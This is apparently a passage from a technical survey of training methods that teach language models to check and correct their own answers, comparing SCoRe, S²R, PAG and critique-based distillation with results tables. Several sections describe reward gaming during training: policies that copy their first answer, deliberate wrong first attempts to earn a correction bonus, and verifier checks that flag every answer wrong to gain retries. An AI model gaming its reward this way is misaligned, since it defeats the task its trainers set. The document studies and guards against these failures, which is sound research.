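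$$\text{second accuracy}=\text{first accuracy}+\text{wrong-to-right}-\text{right-to-wrong}.$$

They also measure edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the first response into the second, divided by the combined length of the two. A value of zero means the second response is an exact copy of the first. A model can reword a response without changing its answer, so it also helps to log how often the final answer changes.

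The table shows their results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition problems from MATH. Their proposed method, SCoRe, is in the last row.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Net change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | −14.2 | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | +0.4 | 2.6% | 2.2% |
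| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 | 5.8% | 1.4% |

When asked to check its work, the untrained model changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones (15.8 out of 52.6) and corrected only about 10% of its wrong answers. The request begins by suggesting that there might be an error, which may have encouraged the model to change right answers.

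### Why copying corrections fails

STaR and Pair-SFT both apply SFT to corrections instead of solutions. For STaR, Kumar and colleagues had the model make two attempts at each problem, kept the pairs that went from wrong to right, and fine-tuned on them, repeating the process three times. For Pair-SFT, they took separate attempts at the same problem and paired a wrong one with a right one. The model generated all of the training text, so a mismatch with an expert's style can't explain the results.

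STaR's examples always change the answer, so they never include a case where the first answer should stand. After training on them, the model changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before. Adding examples in which both attempts are right cut the right-to-wrong rate from 19.6% to 2.2%, but it also halved the wrong-to-right rate. With Pair-SFT, after the same addition, the model's revisions never changed whether an answer was right.

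Kumar and colleagues identify two failures, one of which is that the second attempt copies the first. Before fine-tuning, the model sometimes rewrote large parts of its response, but the fine-tuned models often made no edits.

The other problem is that the learned corrections don't transfer to the model's new mistakes. The training examples contain the original model's mistakes, but fine-tuning changes the model, which then makes different ones. (Compounding errors in copied solutions come from the same kind of mismatch.) Kumar and colleagues tested this by tracking how often the Pair-SFT model corrected two sets of first attempts. During training, its correction rate rose on attempts saved from the original model, even for validation problems, but fell on its own new attempts.

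Results were similar for Gemini 1.0 Pro on programming tasks. Pair-SFT raised the model's success rate at repairing faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2, from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the Pair-SFT model revised its own programs on a different benchmark, HumanEval, its accuracy fell by 1.8 points, while the model without Pair-SFT gained 3.0 points. Testing a model on another model's mistakes can therefore greatly overstate its ability to correct its own.

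### Plain reinforcement learning also stops correcting

Reinforcement learning on fresh attempts removes the mismatch between the mistakes in the training data and the model's own, because the model always trains on its current mistakes, but it doesn't prevent the model from repeating its first answer. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded the second attempt for being correct, both attempts improved, but the second improved no more than the first, and the model soon stopped changing most of its answers.

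If the reward depends only on the second answer, a model can earn it without learning to revise. Suppose one policy gets 60% of the training problems right at first and then corrects another 10%, while a second gets 70% right at first and then repeats its answers. Both get 70% right on the second attempt, so they earn the same reward. The second policy's behaviour may be easier to learn, since it only has to solve problems directly and copy the result. Once a policy rarely changes its answers, it also produces few successful corrections for training to reinforce.

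So the failure isn't specific to imitation.

### SCoRe's two stages

SCoRe, short for Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning, first breaks the link between the two attempts and then trains them together. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the rewards of the two attempts, Stage I maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_2\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

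A KL penalty keeps the policy's first attempt close to the original model's. The policy then can't raise the second reward by answering better the first time, so it has to learn to revise. Kumar and colleagues set the penalty's weight, $\beta$, to 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for programming. A much weaker KL penalty, weighted at 0.01, applies to both attempts throughout training.

Stage II rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress to the second, which then earns

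$$r_2+\alpha(r_2-r_1),\qquad \alpha=10.$$

| First answer, then second | Reward for the first | Second, without the bonus | Second, with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, right | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Right, wrong | 1 | 0 | −10 |
| Right, right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the rewards for both attempts would encourage deliberate mistakes, because a wrong answer followed by a right one would earn 11, while two right answers would earn 2. SCoRe avoids this by training each attempt only on its own reward, so the first attempt gets no credit for a later correction.

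That choice also changes what the bonus does. Once the first attempt $y_1$ is fixed, $r_1$ is a constant, and a constant multiplied by $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own second attempts. The average update for the second attempt is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_2}\big[(r_2+\alpha(r_2-r_1))\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_1)\big]=(1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{y_2}\big[r_2\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_1)\big].$$

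With $\alpha=10$, this is the same as multiplying the second attempt's reward by 11. On average, the bonus gives the second attempt more weight relative to the first attempt and the KL penalty, and it doesn't single out changed answers. Its effect can still differ in any one batch, because changed answers get by far the largest rewards and penalties.

### What SCoRe gained

SCoRe raised accuracy on the second attempt by 23.0 points, from 41.4% to 64.4%. The table of rates shows that most of the gain, 14.4 points, came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Better first attempts added 7.4 points, and correcting more wrong answers added 1.2. The model corrected 14.5% of its wrong first answers, up from about 10%, but it had fewer to correct.

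The untrained model's second attempt is also a weak baseline, since anyone using that model would stop after the first. The gain over the untrained model's first attempt is 11.8 points. Self-Refine, which uses only prompts, lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 51.8%.

On HumanEval, more of the improvement came from the corrections. The SCoRe-trained model's first attempts were slightly less accurate than the untrained model's (52.4% against 53.7%), but its second attempts reached 64.6%. It corrected a wrong first answer on 15.2% of problems, compared with 7.9% for the untrained model.

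Kumar and colleagues then removed parts of the method, again on MATH:

| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| No Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| No progress bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR instead of reinforcement learning in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

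The bonus added 1.8 points on the second attempt, or nine of the 500 problems, which is too few to be sure of from one run. The second row gives the fairest comparison for a trainer. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 61.8% with one attempt, and SCoRe reached 64.4% with two.

A second attempt takes as much compute as another independent sample, so it should also beat majority voting with the same number of responses. With 32 responses per problem, voting over independent answers added 7.4 points, while using half of the responses for corrections before voting added 10.5. Over ten attempts, accuracy rose only slightly after the second and then levelled off.

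### Writing a check before the new attempt

SCoRe's policy always writes a second answer, without stating whether the first was wrong. Two methods from 2025 add an explicit check. One is *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), in which the policy alternates between solving the problem and checking its answer within one response, and stops when a check accepts the answer.

S²R begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 3,000 to 5,000 examples per model. Each example contains up to three of the model's own wrong attempts, each followed by a check that rejects it, and ends with a correct attempt and a check that accepts it. Examples for harder problems include more wrong attempts. The loss excludes the wrong attempts, so the model learns to write the checks and the final solution but not to repeat the mistakes.

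Existing language models wrote the checks, and they tended to re-solve the problem. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, such checks accepted 91% of correct first answers but caught only 57% of wrong ones. Checks that examined the answer without re-solving the problem caught 68% of wrong answers but accepted only 83% of correct ones. Ma and colleagues chose the second kind for training because it was less biased towards accepting answers.

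Reinforcement learning then takes one of two forms. Outcome-level training gives the whole response a reward of +1 or −1, depending on whether its last answer is correct. Process-level training scores every attempt and every check, and compares each with others that came after the same sequence of successes and failures. The table gives average accuracy over seven mathematics tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
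|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6% | 35.3% | 36.6% |
| SFT on the dataset's own solutions | 42.1% | 30.8% | 22.7% |
| SFT on long reasoning by QwQ-32B-Preview | 58.4% | 42.0% | 39.5% |
| S²R, SFT only | 59.3% | 42.4% | 36.7% |
| S²R, process-level | 62.0% | 44.2% | 38.2% |
| S²R, outcome-level | 62.4% | 44.1% | 40.3% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that learning to check and correct is an effective alternative to copying long reasoning. In the third and fourth rows, where both methods used equal numbers of examples, they nearly tie on the two Qwen models, and copying does better on Llama. S²R moves ahead on all three models only after reinforcement learning, which the models that copied QwQ didn't get. A fair test would give both groups reinforcement learning.

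In PAG (Policy as Generative Verifier; Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), the model revises its answer only if its own check finds the answer wrong. The reward covers each attempt and each verdict, so PAG needs neither supervised fine-tuning nor a separate first stage. Jiang and colleagues also reran SCoRe and plain two-attempt reinforcement learning. Each entry in the table gives accuracy on the first attempt and after correction. The first two models were tested on 500 MATH problems, and the third column averages four tests.

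| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% → 52.4% | 28.7% → 26.6% | 32.7% → 32.8% |
| Single attempts | 61.6% → 62.4% | 32.4% → 32.4% | 34.7% → 35.5% |
| Plain two-attempt | 62.1% → 64.0% | 33.3% → 35.4% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| SCoRe | 61.9% → 63.9% | 32.0% → 35.2% | 34.8% → 37.4% |
| PAG | 62.2% → 65.2% | 35.1% → 36.7% | 36.3% → 38.3% |

Plain two-attempt training again made the policy stop changing its answers, and SCoRe only partly prevented this. Yet SCoRe only matched the plain method on the two smaller tests and scored half a point higher on the third. This casts doubt on how much its extra stage adds, though the rerun may not closely reproduce the original method. SCoRe's code isn't public, and Jiang and colleagues report training without the KL penalty that is central to Stage I. They set $\alpha$ to 1 and found that values of 5 and 10 gave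 no improvement.

PAG leads plain training by 1.2 to 1.4 points. Giving plain training three attempts, to match PAG's three pieces of text, narrowed the lead on the smallest model to 0.7 points.

The PAG model is much better at spotting its errors than at fixing them. At 1.5 billion parameters, it flags 65.8% of its wrong answers, or about 24.9% of all problems. It also wrongly flags correct answers on another 5.5% of problems. Revision raises accuracy by 3.0 points. The model therefore fixes at most 8.5% of problems, about a third of the wrong answers it flags, and it fixes that many only if revision makes every wrongly flagged answer incorrect.

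Changing the rewards made PAG's checks collapse in several ways, which a trainer can use as warning signs:

- When credit for later attempts flowed back to the check, the model called every answer wrong, because that bought it another try.
- When only the last output earned a reward, it called every answer right.
- Without a reward for the first attempt, it could write an arbitrary answer, correctly reject it, and only then solve the problem.

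Later work keeps parts of this design. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains models to write the code behind a chart. It first samples many second attempts from one shared first attempt and trains only the second attempts, then trains both attempts together. Results labeled SCoRe aren't always comparable. In the SCoRe baseline in *DRIFT* (2026), the model is told when its first answer is wrong, which removes the hardest part of the task.

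### Does the skill survive an argument?

A model that has learned when to revise should not change its answer because of a bad objection. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) tested this by training Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B with SCoRe, using three seeds and SCoRe's original bonus and KL weights. After its first answer, the model received an argument against that answer and had to judge the argument before answering again.

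Self-Disagreement, which its developers compare with SCoRe, has the policy answer a question, argue against its answer in a separate context, judge that argument and answer again. Training rewards correct answers and judgments, and penalises the policy equally for abandoning a correct answer and for rejecting a valid correction. It never rewards the opposing argument, so the policy has no incentive to argue weakly.

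| Average over nine benchmarks, first answer → after the model's own objection | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53.3% → 50.0% | 27.0% → 19.9% |
| SCoRe | 55.3% → 53.2% | 32.9% → 31.5% |
| Self-Disagreement | 55.6% → 55.9% | 36.9% → 37.8% |

SCoRe improved the first answers and narrowed the gap between first and second answers, but the second answers were still worse. In a separate test, every model received the same first answers and the same objections from 17 challengers. Qwen3-8B kept a right answer against a wrong objection 53.4% of the time before training and 49.6% after SCoRe, while Gemma's rate rose from 24.8% to 31.9%. With Self-Disagreement, both models reached 89.4% but accepted fewer of the valid objections (58.3% for Qwen, compared with 84.0% before training).

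The test favors Self-Disagreement, which was trained on arguments of this kind, while SCoRe was trained with only a general request to look for errors. It still shows that SCoRe's skill is narrow. Even Self-Disagreement gained less than a point from reconsidering its own answers. Its gains were larger when Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the objections, but a stronger model's argument adds outside information.

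### When checking moves inside the response

Reasoning models trained with a verifiable reward check their own work before they finish, so they often don't need a separate prompt to revise. The model can correct a mistake partway through a solution, and a single reward covers the mistake, the correction and the final answer. But a response that gets the answer right the first time and then confirms it still earns the same reward as one that makes a mistake and corrects it.

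A trainer can measure how often a model corrects itself by comparing the first candidate answer in a response with the final one. *First Try Matters* (2025) did this and found that most of the reflection after the first candidate reaffirmed it. In most cases, less than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. Comparing answers misses any mistake that the model fixes before it states a first answer, so this method underestimates how much the model corrects itself.

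A separate request may still help where the model's own "wait" doesn't. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, cut failed responses at various points and had the model continue from there. Inserting "wait" or an instruction to try another way into the model's own text gave about the same success rate as inserting nothing. The same words worked much better as a new message from the user.

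A correction method built on this uses a small trained network to pick where to cut the response, and leaves the reasoning model unchanged. Across four models and six mathematics tests, it raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 55.3%. Part of that gain may come from completing unfinished responses rather than from finding errors. The method inserts a request for a concise solution and sends every response without a readable answer for correction, and Qwen3-4B's starting score of 32.6% on AIME 2024 is low enough to suggest that many responses hit the length limit. Comparing only responses that had finished would show how much of the gain comes from correcting mistakes.

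## Giving the teacher a diagnosis instead of a solution

A teacher with a solution in its prompt often fails to identify where the policy's rollout goes wrong. Several methods from 2026 therefore have a model write a critique of the rollout first, and the teacher then scores the same rollout with that critique in its prompt. The policy still learns token by token from its own rollouts.

These methods share a procedure:

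1. The policy writes one or more rollouts, and a program checks the final answers.
2. A critic, often a copy of the policy, compares a wrong rollout with a reference solution or with a successful rollout on the same problem.
3. The critic quotes the faulty sentence and explains what is wrong with it.
4. The teacher scores the original rollout with the critique in its prompt. The update moves the policy towards the teacher's probabilities, often only from the quoted sentence onwards.

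*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai et al., 2026) gives a simple example in which Qwen3-1.7B had to find the residue of $\sin(1/z)$ at zero, the coefficient of $1/z$ in its series expansion. The model correctly identified an essential singularity at zero and no poles, but concluded that the residue was 0. A critique by GPT-5.2 quoted that conclusion and explained that a residue also exists at an essential singularity. The series here begins with $1/z$, so the residue is 1. A reference solution contains the same answer, but a teacher that sees only the solution has to infer the policy's misconception.

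### ROSD: a separate critique for each rollout

In *Beyond Imitation*, Zhao and colleagues propose Reflective On-policy Self-Distillation (ROSD). The policy generates eight rollouts per problem. For each wrong rollout, a critic is given the problem, the correct answer, the wrong rollout and the shortest correct rollout of the eight. The critic quotes the first faulty sentence and explains how to fix it. For each correct rollout, it explains why the reasoning works.

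The teacher's prompt contains only the explanation, not the full correct rollout, and introduces it as the key idea for solving the question. The explanation omits the solution's wording and most of its steps, but it sometimes includes the answer. In the paper's worked example, about the fitness of a mutated protein, the explanation ends by naming the correct option.

If the quoted sentence begins at token $k$ and the explanation is $e$, the loss for a wrong rollout is

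$$L_{\text{ROSD}}=\sum_{t\ge k}\text{JSD}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,e,y_{<t})\big).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. It can't exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which limits how much any one position adds to the loss. If the software can't find the quote in the rollout, the loss covers the whole rollout. The loss also covers every token of a correct rollout, so ROSD excludes valid reasoning from the loss only when that reasoning precedes an error.

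To justify starting at the error, Zhao and colleagues measured how far SDPO's teacher, which has a successful rollout in its prompt, diverges from the policy. Claude Opus 5 marked the first error in wrong rollouts by Qwen3-4B. The mean divergence was higher before the error than in the faulty sentence: 0.98 against 0.89 in biology, 0.91 against 0.76 in physics and 0.91 against 0.85 in materials science. SDPO therefore put more pressure on text that needed no correction than on the error itself. Part of the difference may come from position, because the two prompts can lead to different styles at the start of a rollout.

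The table gives average accuracy over five test sets, four of science questions and one of tool use. The last two columns each show results for ROSD with one part changed.

| Model | Start | GRPO | SDPO | ROSD | Full solution instead of critique | Loss on the whole rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 51.3% | 69.9% | 67.0% | 72.8% | 67.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.1% | 72.0% | 72.5% | 73.5% | 70.5% | 72.3% |
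| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0% | 52.7% | 50.3% | 53.4% | 51.0% | 52.3% |

The paper's "OPSD" baseline is actually SDPO, because Zhao and colleagues left out methods that need reference solutions. ROSD beat SDPO by 5.8, 1.0 and 3.1 points and GRPO by 3.0, 1.5 and 0.7. The test sets have only 50 to 210 questions each, so the smaller leads could be noise. Replacing the critique with a full solution lowered scores by 2.4 to 5.3 points, while training on the whole rollout lowered them by 1.1 to 3.1, so the critique mattered more than where the loss started.

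ROSD's clearest advantage over SDPO is in long runs. Zhao and colleagues made ten passes through the training data (about 590 steps in chemistry and 260 in materials science). On Qwen3-4B, SDPO improved quickly and then collapsed in both subjects, on both training rollouts and test questions. On Qwen3-8B in materials science, SDPO's accuracy on training rollouts stayed high while its test accuracy steadily fell. ROSD learned faster than GRPO at the start, then stayed stable or kept improving.

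However, the two methods also treat the teacher differently. ROSD's teacher stayed frozen, while SDPO's moved towards the policy at every step, which Kim and colleagues had found to do worse. Running SDPO with a frozen teacher would show whether the critique or the freezing prevented the collapse. The ablation suggests that freezing doesn't fully explain ROSD's higher accuracy, since the version with a full solution did no better than SDPO on average, assuming it kept ROSD's frozen teacher.

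ROSD also lost less accuracy than SDPO outside the training subject, but GRPO did better than both. Zhao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on each of the five domains and tested them on the other four and on AIME 2024. GRPO had the highest average in all ten cases, ahead of ROSD by 1.2 to 7.4 points. After chemistry training, for instance, Qwen3-8B scored 43.1% on AIME with GRPO, 34.0% with ROSD and 9.0% with SDPO. These results give little reason to prefer ROSD to GRPO for training general reasoning ability.

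### Does the teacher react at the error?

ROSD's results don't show whether a critique makes the teacher respond to the mistake itself. Maniparambil and colleagues tested this directly on competition mathematics and on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each character always lies or always tells the truth. They took wrong rollouts from three models, used a grader model to flag faulty sentences, and kept a flag only if two judge models accepted it.

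They then scored each rollout with and without a solution or critique in the teacher's prompt and took two measurements at each token. The first is the KL divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities, which should be larger at an error if the teacher detects it. The second is the change in log-probability of the token the policy wrote, which should be negative at an error. From both, they subtracted the effect of a solution or critique written for a different problem, to remove changes caused just by having that kind of text in the prompt.

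To compare rollouts, they looked at the 20 tokens after the first faulty sentence and at windows of the same length after correct sentences earlier in the rollout:

$$Z=\frac{\text{mean at the error}-\text{mean over the correct windows}}{\text{standard deviation over the correct windows}}.$$

If the correct windows average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.04 and the error window averages 0.13, then $Z$ is 0.75. They also subtracted the score they got by treating a random correct sentence as the error, so a teacher that doesn't react to errors scores about zero.

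The table covers the harder mathematics problems. The first number in each cell is $Z$ for the size of the teacher's reaction, and the second is $Z$ for the change in probability of the policy's tokens. A useful teacher has a positive first number and a negative second one.

| In the teacher's prompt | Qwen3-1.7B | Olmo-3-7B-Think | Olmo-3-32B-Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | +0.07, +0.17 | −0.01, −0.03 | +0.15, −0.06 |
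| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.78, −0.54 | +0.88, −0.49 | +1.20, −0.62 |
| Critique by the same model | +0.18, −0.07 | +0.33, −0.14 | +0.40, −0.42 |

When given a reference solution, none of the three teachers reacted clearly at the error, and the smallest one made the faulty tokens more likely. When given GPT-5.2's critique, all three made those tokens less likely. GPT-5.2 had the same reference solution as the teachers, so the difference comes from turning it into a statement about the particular rollout. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that locating an error requires searching through the reasoning. A model can do this while it writes, but a scoring pass only produces next-token probabilities.

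GPT-5.2 was also one of the two judges that decided what counted as an error, which may have favoured its critiques. A second test used errors labelled by people and critiques written by GPT-5. These critiques again made the teacher react at the error for both models tested, but they clearly lowered the probability of the faulty tokens for only one. For the other, the effect appeared after the researchers excluded tokens quoted in the critique, possibly because quoting a token in the prompt makes it more likely.

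Self-written critiques were much weaker, mainly because small models are poor at finding their errors. GPT-5.2 quoted a sentence within five sentences of a labelled error in 57% to 67% of Qwen3-1.7B's wrong rollouts, depending on the task. Qwen3-8B did so in 22% to 27%, and Qwen3-1.7B did so in 18% to 21% of its own rollouts. The smallest model's critiques are only a little better than guessing, because a critique may contain five quotes, and five random quotes from a rollout of about 500 sentences would land that close to a given error about 10% of the time.

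On the harder mathematics problems, a larger Qwen3-8B teacher given GPT-5.2's full critique reacted at the error (+0.91) and made the faulty tokens less likely (−0.62). With only the quotes and no explanation, it still reacted at the error (+0.90) but no longer made the faulty tokens less likely (+0.03). So a trainer can't replace the explanation with a marker of where the error is.

Critiques also address a problem that Kaur and colleagues found, which is that teachers given a solution penalize reconsidering. In Knights and Knaves puzzles, Maniparambil and colleagues looked at tokens where the critique had strongly changed the teacher's probabilities. A word such as "wait" or "but" became the teacher's first choice at 23.9% of these tokens after an error, against 7.7% after correct sentences. With a reference solution instead of a critique, the share was 4.9% in both cases. A critique can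 thus encourage the policy to reconsider mainly after it has made an error.

The evidence from training is much more limited than the measurements. Maniparambil and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct for 100 steps on 320 Knights and Knaves puzzles with four to eight people, then tested it on larger puzzles. GRPO scored 50.9%. Adding a critique-based term gained 5.5 points, about the same as adding a teacher with the reference solution (5.8). Using both raised accuracy to 60.6% with critiques by GPT-5-mini and to 59.3% with the model's own, compared with 56.7% for the solution alone. With only 300 larger puzzles, each score has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the extra gain from critiques could be due to chance. On puzzles of the trained sizes, the model's own critiques lowered accuracy from 74.5% to 73.5%.

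A smaller pilot tested groups in which every attempt is wrong, which give GRPO no learning signal. Olmo-3-7B-Think trained for 30 steps on four puzzles that it had failed to solve in 64 attempts each. GRPO solved one of them, and training with critiques solved two of the other three. The pilot used four puzzles and one seed, so it shows only that learning from such groups is possible.

### New guidance after each failed retry

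A single critique may fix one mistake and leave another. *Learning from Evolving Errors* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the critic respond to each new failure. The method, AIR-OPD, starts with one rollout. If the rollout is wrong, the critic consults a reference solution, quotes the first error and writes guidance for fixing it. The policy tries again with this guidance in its prompt. If the retry also fails, the critic writes new guidance based on that attempt. The process stops after a correct answer or three rounds of guidance.

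In one training example, two people each draw two candies from a jar of ten red and ten blue, and the policy has to find the probability that they get the same colours. The policy first wrote 190 × 153 = 29,170 and counted only the cases in which all four candies were the same colour. The critic corrected the product to 29,070. The policy fixed this but repeated its later mistakes and gave the same wrong answer. In the second round of guidance, the critic pointed out the missing case, in which each person draws one red and one blue candy, and the policy's next attempt was correct.

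At each round, the frozen teacher scores the latest failed response with the new guidance in view. Training starts at the quoted error. To decide where to stop, AIR-OPD measures how much probability the teacher moves to tokens other than the ones written. It ends at the first paragraph break that takes in 90% of the total from the error onwards. The rounds then get weights in proportion to

$$0.8^{t}\times1.5^{s_t},$$

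where $t$ counts rounds from zero and $s_t$ is 1 if the next retry succeeds and 0 otherwise. In the candy example, the first round gets $1$ and the second gets $0.8\times1.5=1.2$, so their shares of the loss are about 45% and 55%.

AIR-OPD doesn't need a correct rollout, which is its main practical difference from ROSD. It can learn from problems that the policy always fails, as long as they have a reference solution. Li and colleagues trained on 15,650 problems with solutions written by GPT-5.5. The mathematics scores given below are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, and the other scores are averages over two tests of general and scientific knowledge.

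| Training | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | Qwen3-4B, other | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Qwen3-8B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 57.2% | 61.8% | 61.0% |
| SFT on the reference solutions | 58.2% | 47.6% | 60.8% | 51.2% |
| GRPO | 62.3% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 60.6% |
| OPSD | 63.1% | 55.3% | 64.7% | 59.6% |
| AIR-OPD, policy as critic | 65.8% | 56.9% | 66.9% | 60.9% |
| AIR-OPD, Qwen3.5-27B as critic | 66.7% | 56.8% | 67.4% | 61.1% |

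AIR-OPD beat OPSD's mathematics average by 2.7 points on the smaller model and 2.2 on the larger when the policy was its own critic. That average covers 90 questions, so each gain amounts to two or three questions. Using a larger critic added less than a point. Unlike SFT and OPSD, AIR-OPD kept nearly all of the accuracy on other subjects.

Li and colleagues also varied parts of the method on Qwen3-4B. OPSD trained only on failed rollouts scored 62.5%, so selecting failures doesn't explain the gain. One round of guidance raised that score by about 1.1 to 1.5 points, and three rounds added roughly 2 to 3 more. Most of the improvement over OPSD therefore came from renewing the guidance. A fourth round added little, and a fifth slightly lowered the score. Training on the whole failed response lowered the score by 1.1 points, consistent with ROSD's ablation.

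The benefit of later rounds is somewhat surprising, because the policy trains in those rounds with its earlier attempt and the earlier guidance in its prompt, and it has neither when tested. AIR-OPD led OPSD and GRPO at every checkpoint, but the runs lasted only 100 steps, too short to show whether it avoids a late collapse.

### Strategy hints, earlier attempts and expert solutions

A short hint about the problem is another alternative to a full solution. It takes less work to produce than a diagnosis, and the trainer can prepare it in advance because it doesn't depend on the rollout. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu et al., 2026) used a large model to reduce each reference solution to three kinds of hint. One names a method or theorem, another describes the problem independently of the method, and the third gives only the type of problem. The solutions averaged 657 tokens and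 the hints 18 to 39. The table shows results for OPSD with each of these, taking the best score on each of the three competition tests over 200 steps and averaging the three.

| In the teacher's prompt | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Named strategy | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Description of the problem | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Type of problem | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
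| Final answer only | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

Over three seeds, the two least specific hints beat the full solution by 0.7 and 1.0 points on Qwen3-4B and by 0.3 and 0.5 on Qwen3-8B. At 1.7B, there was almost no difference. Small models may need a worked procedure because they can't reconstruct one from a hint. But a hint that names only the problem type gives the teacher almost no information, and it still matched a full solution. This fits the earlier finding that much of OPSD's gain comes from the teacher's thinking mode. A run with an empty hint would show whether the hints contribute anything.

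Tian and colleagues also found that the full solution changed the teacher's probabilities most at every model size, even where it gave worse results than a hint. A trainer therefore can't choose between prompts by measuring how much each one changes the teacher's probabilities.

Another option is to show the teacher the policy's own attempts. Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*, compared three ways of doing this without a GRPO term. The first moves the policy towards a teacher with a correct solution, as SDPO does. The second moves it away from a teacher with an incorrect attempt. The third combines them, which gives the policy's token $y_t$ the advantage

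$$A_t=\tfrac12\log\frac{p_+(y_t)}{p_-(y_t)},$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities under the teachers with the correct and incorrect attempts. Any habit that both teachers share cancels. In the earlier example, a teacher with a solution gave "wait" a probability of 0.04, which meant an advantage of −0.92. If a teacher with an incorrect attempt gives it 0.05, the combined advantage is only ½ ln(0.04/0.05) ≈ −0.11, which barely discourages reconsidering.

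Moving towards the correct solution made responses shorter. In mathematics, it raised accuracy on the training problems but not on the tests. Moving away from the incorrect attempt brought an early gain, but responses then grew until they hit the length limit, and accuracy collapsed. The combined method improved steadily and kept responses well below the limit in all three settings, including one with a model that was already thinking. The method depends on which tokens receive which advantages. On a word puzzle, accuracy on the training problems reached 85.5% after 50 steps, but only 62.2% when Baumann and colleagues shuffled the advantages within each response.

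They also replaced the policy's own correct attempt in the teachers' prompts with an expert solution. When the prompts included the policy's own attempt and thinking, the policy's thinking grew from about 6,000 tokens to 12,800. It shrank to 1,200 with the attempt alone, and to 600 with an expert solution, also without thinking. Leaving out the thinking thus had a much larger effect than switching to an expert solution. An expert solution that includes the expert's thinking might do much less harm.

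*Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces LEAF, which gives the teacher the policy's previous attempt and the feedback on it. The policy attempts each problem 20 times in sequence, usually with the previous attempt in its prompt. For programs, the feedback lists failed tests, and for mathematics it shows only whether the answer was right. The trainer keeps the prompts that led to a correct answer and gives them to the teacher, while the policy gets only the problem.

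LEAF averaged 64.7% on tests of programming, mathematics and science with Qwen3-8B, compared with 63.1% for GRPO and 60.1% for SDPO. With Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the averages were 63.0%, 60.4% and 57.7%. SFT on rewritten versions of LEAF's correct answers reached only about 58% on both models, so how the policy learned from these attempts mattered more than having correct answers. LEAF also made responses 1.6 times as long as before training. Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with thinking off, so part of the gain on that model may again come from learning to deliberate in that mode.

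### What a wrong critique can teach

A critique can mislead the policy in two ways. If it marks a correct step as wrong, the teacher may lower the probability of sound reasoning. If it quotes a sentence that comes after the real error, a method that starts training at the quote never corrects the error.

Small models often write such critiques. In one puzzle, Qwen3-1.7B listed five errors in its own rollout, called all five correct, and then copied out the reference answer. A teacher with this critique gets the answer but no diagnosis. ROSD's protein example shows a subtler problem. The policy had guessed that the mutated protein's fitness was 0.0, and the critique's explanation was that some mutants keep a low but non-zero fitness, so the answer had to be 0.008. This explanation justifies a known answer without giving the policy a way to calculate it.

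So far, there is better evidence that wrong critiques waste training than that they damage the policy. Maniparambil and colleagues found that when a critique pointed somewhere other than the error people had labelled, it no longer made the faulty tokens less likely. They didn't measure its effect on the correct tokens it wrongly marked as faulty. In their training runs, GPT-5-mini's critiques added 3.9 points on larger puzzles, and the model's own unreliable critiques still added 2.6. But some of that gain could come from answers copied into the critiques.

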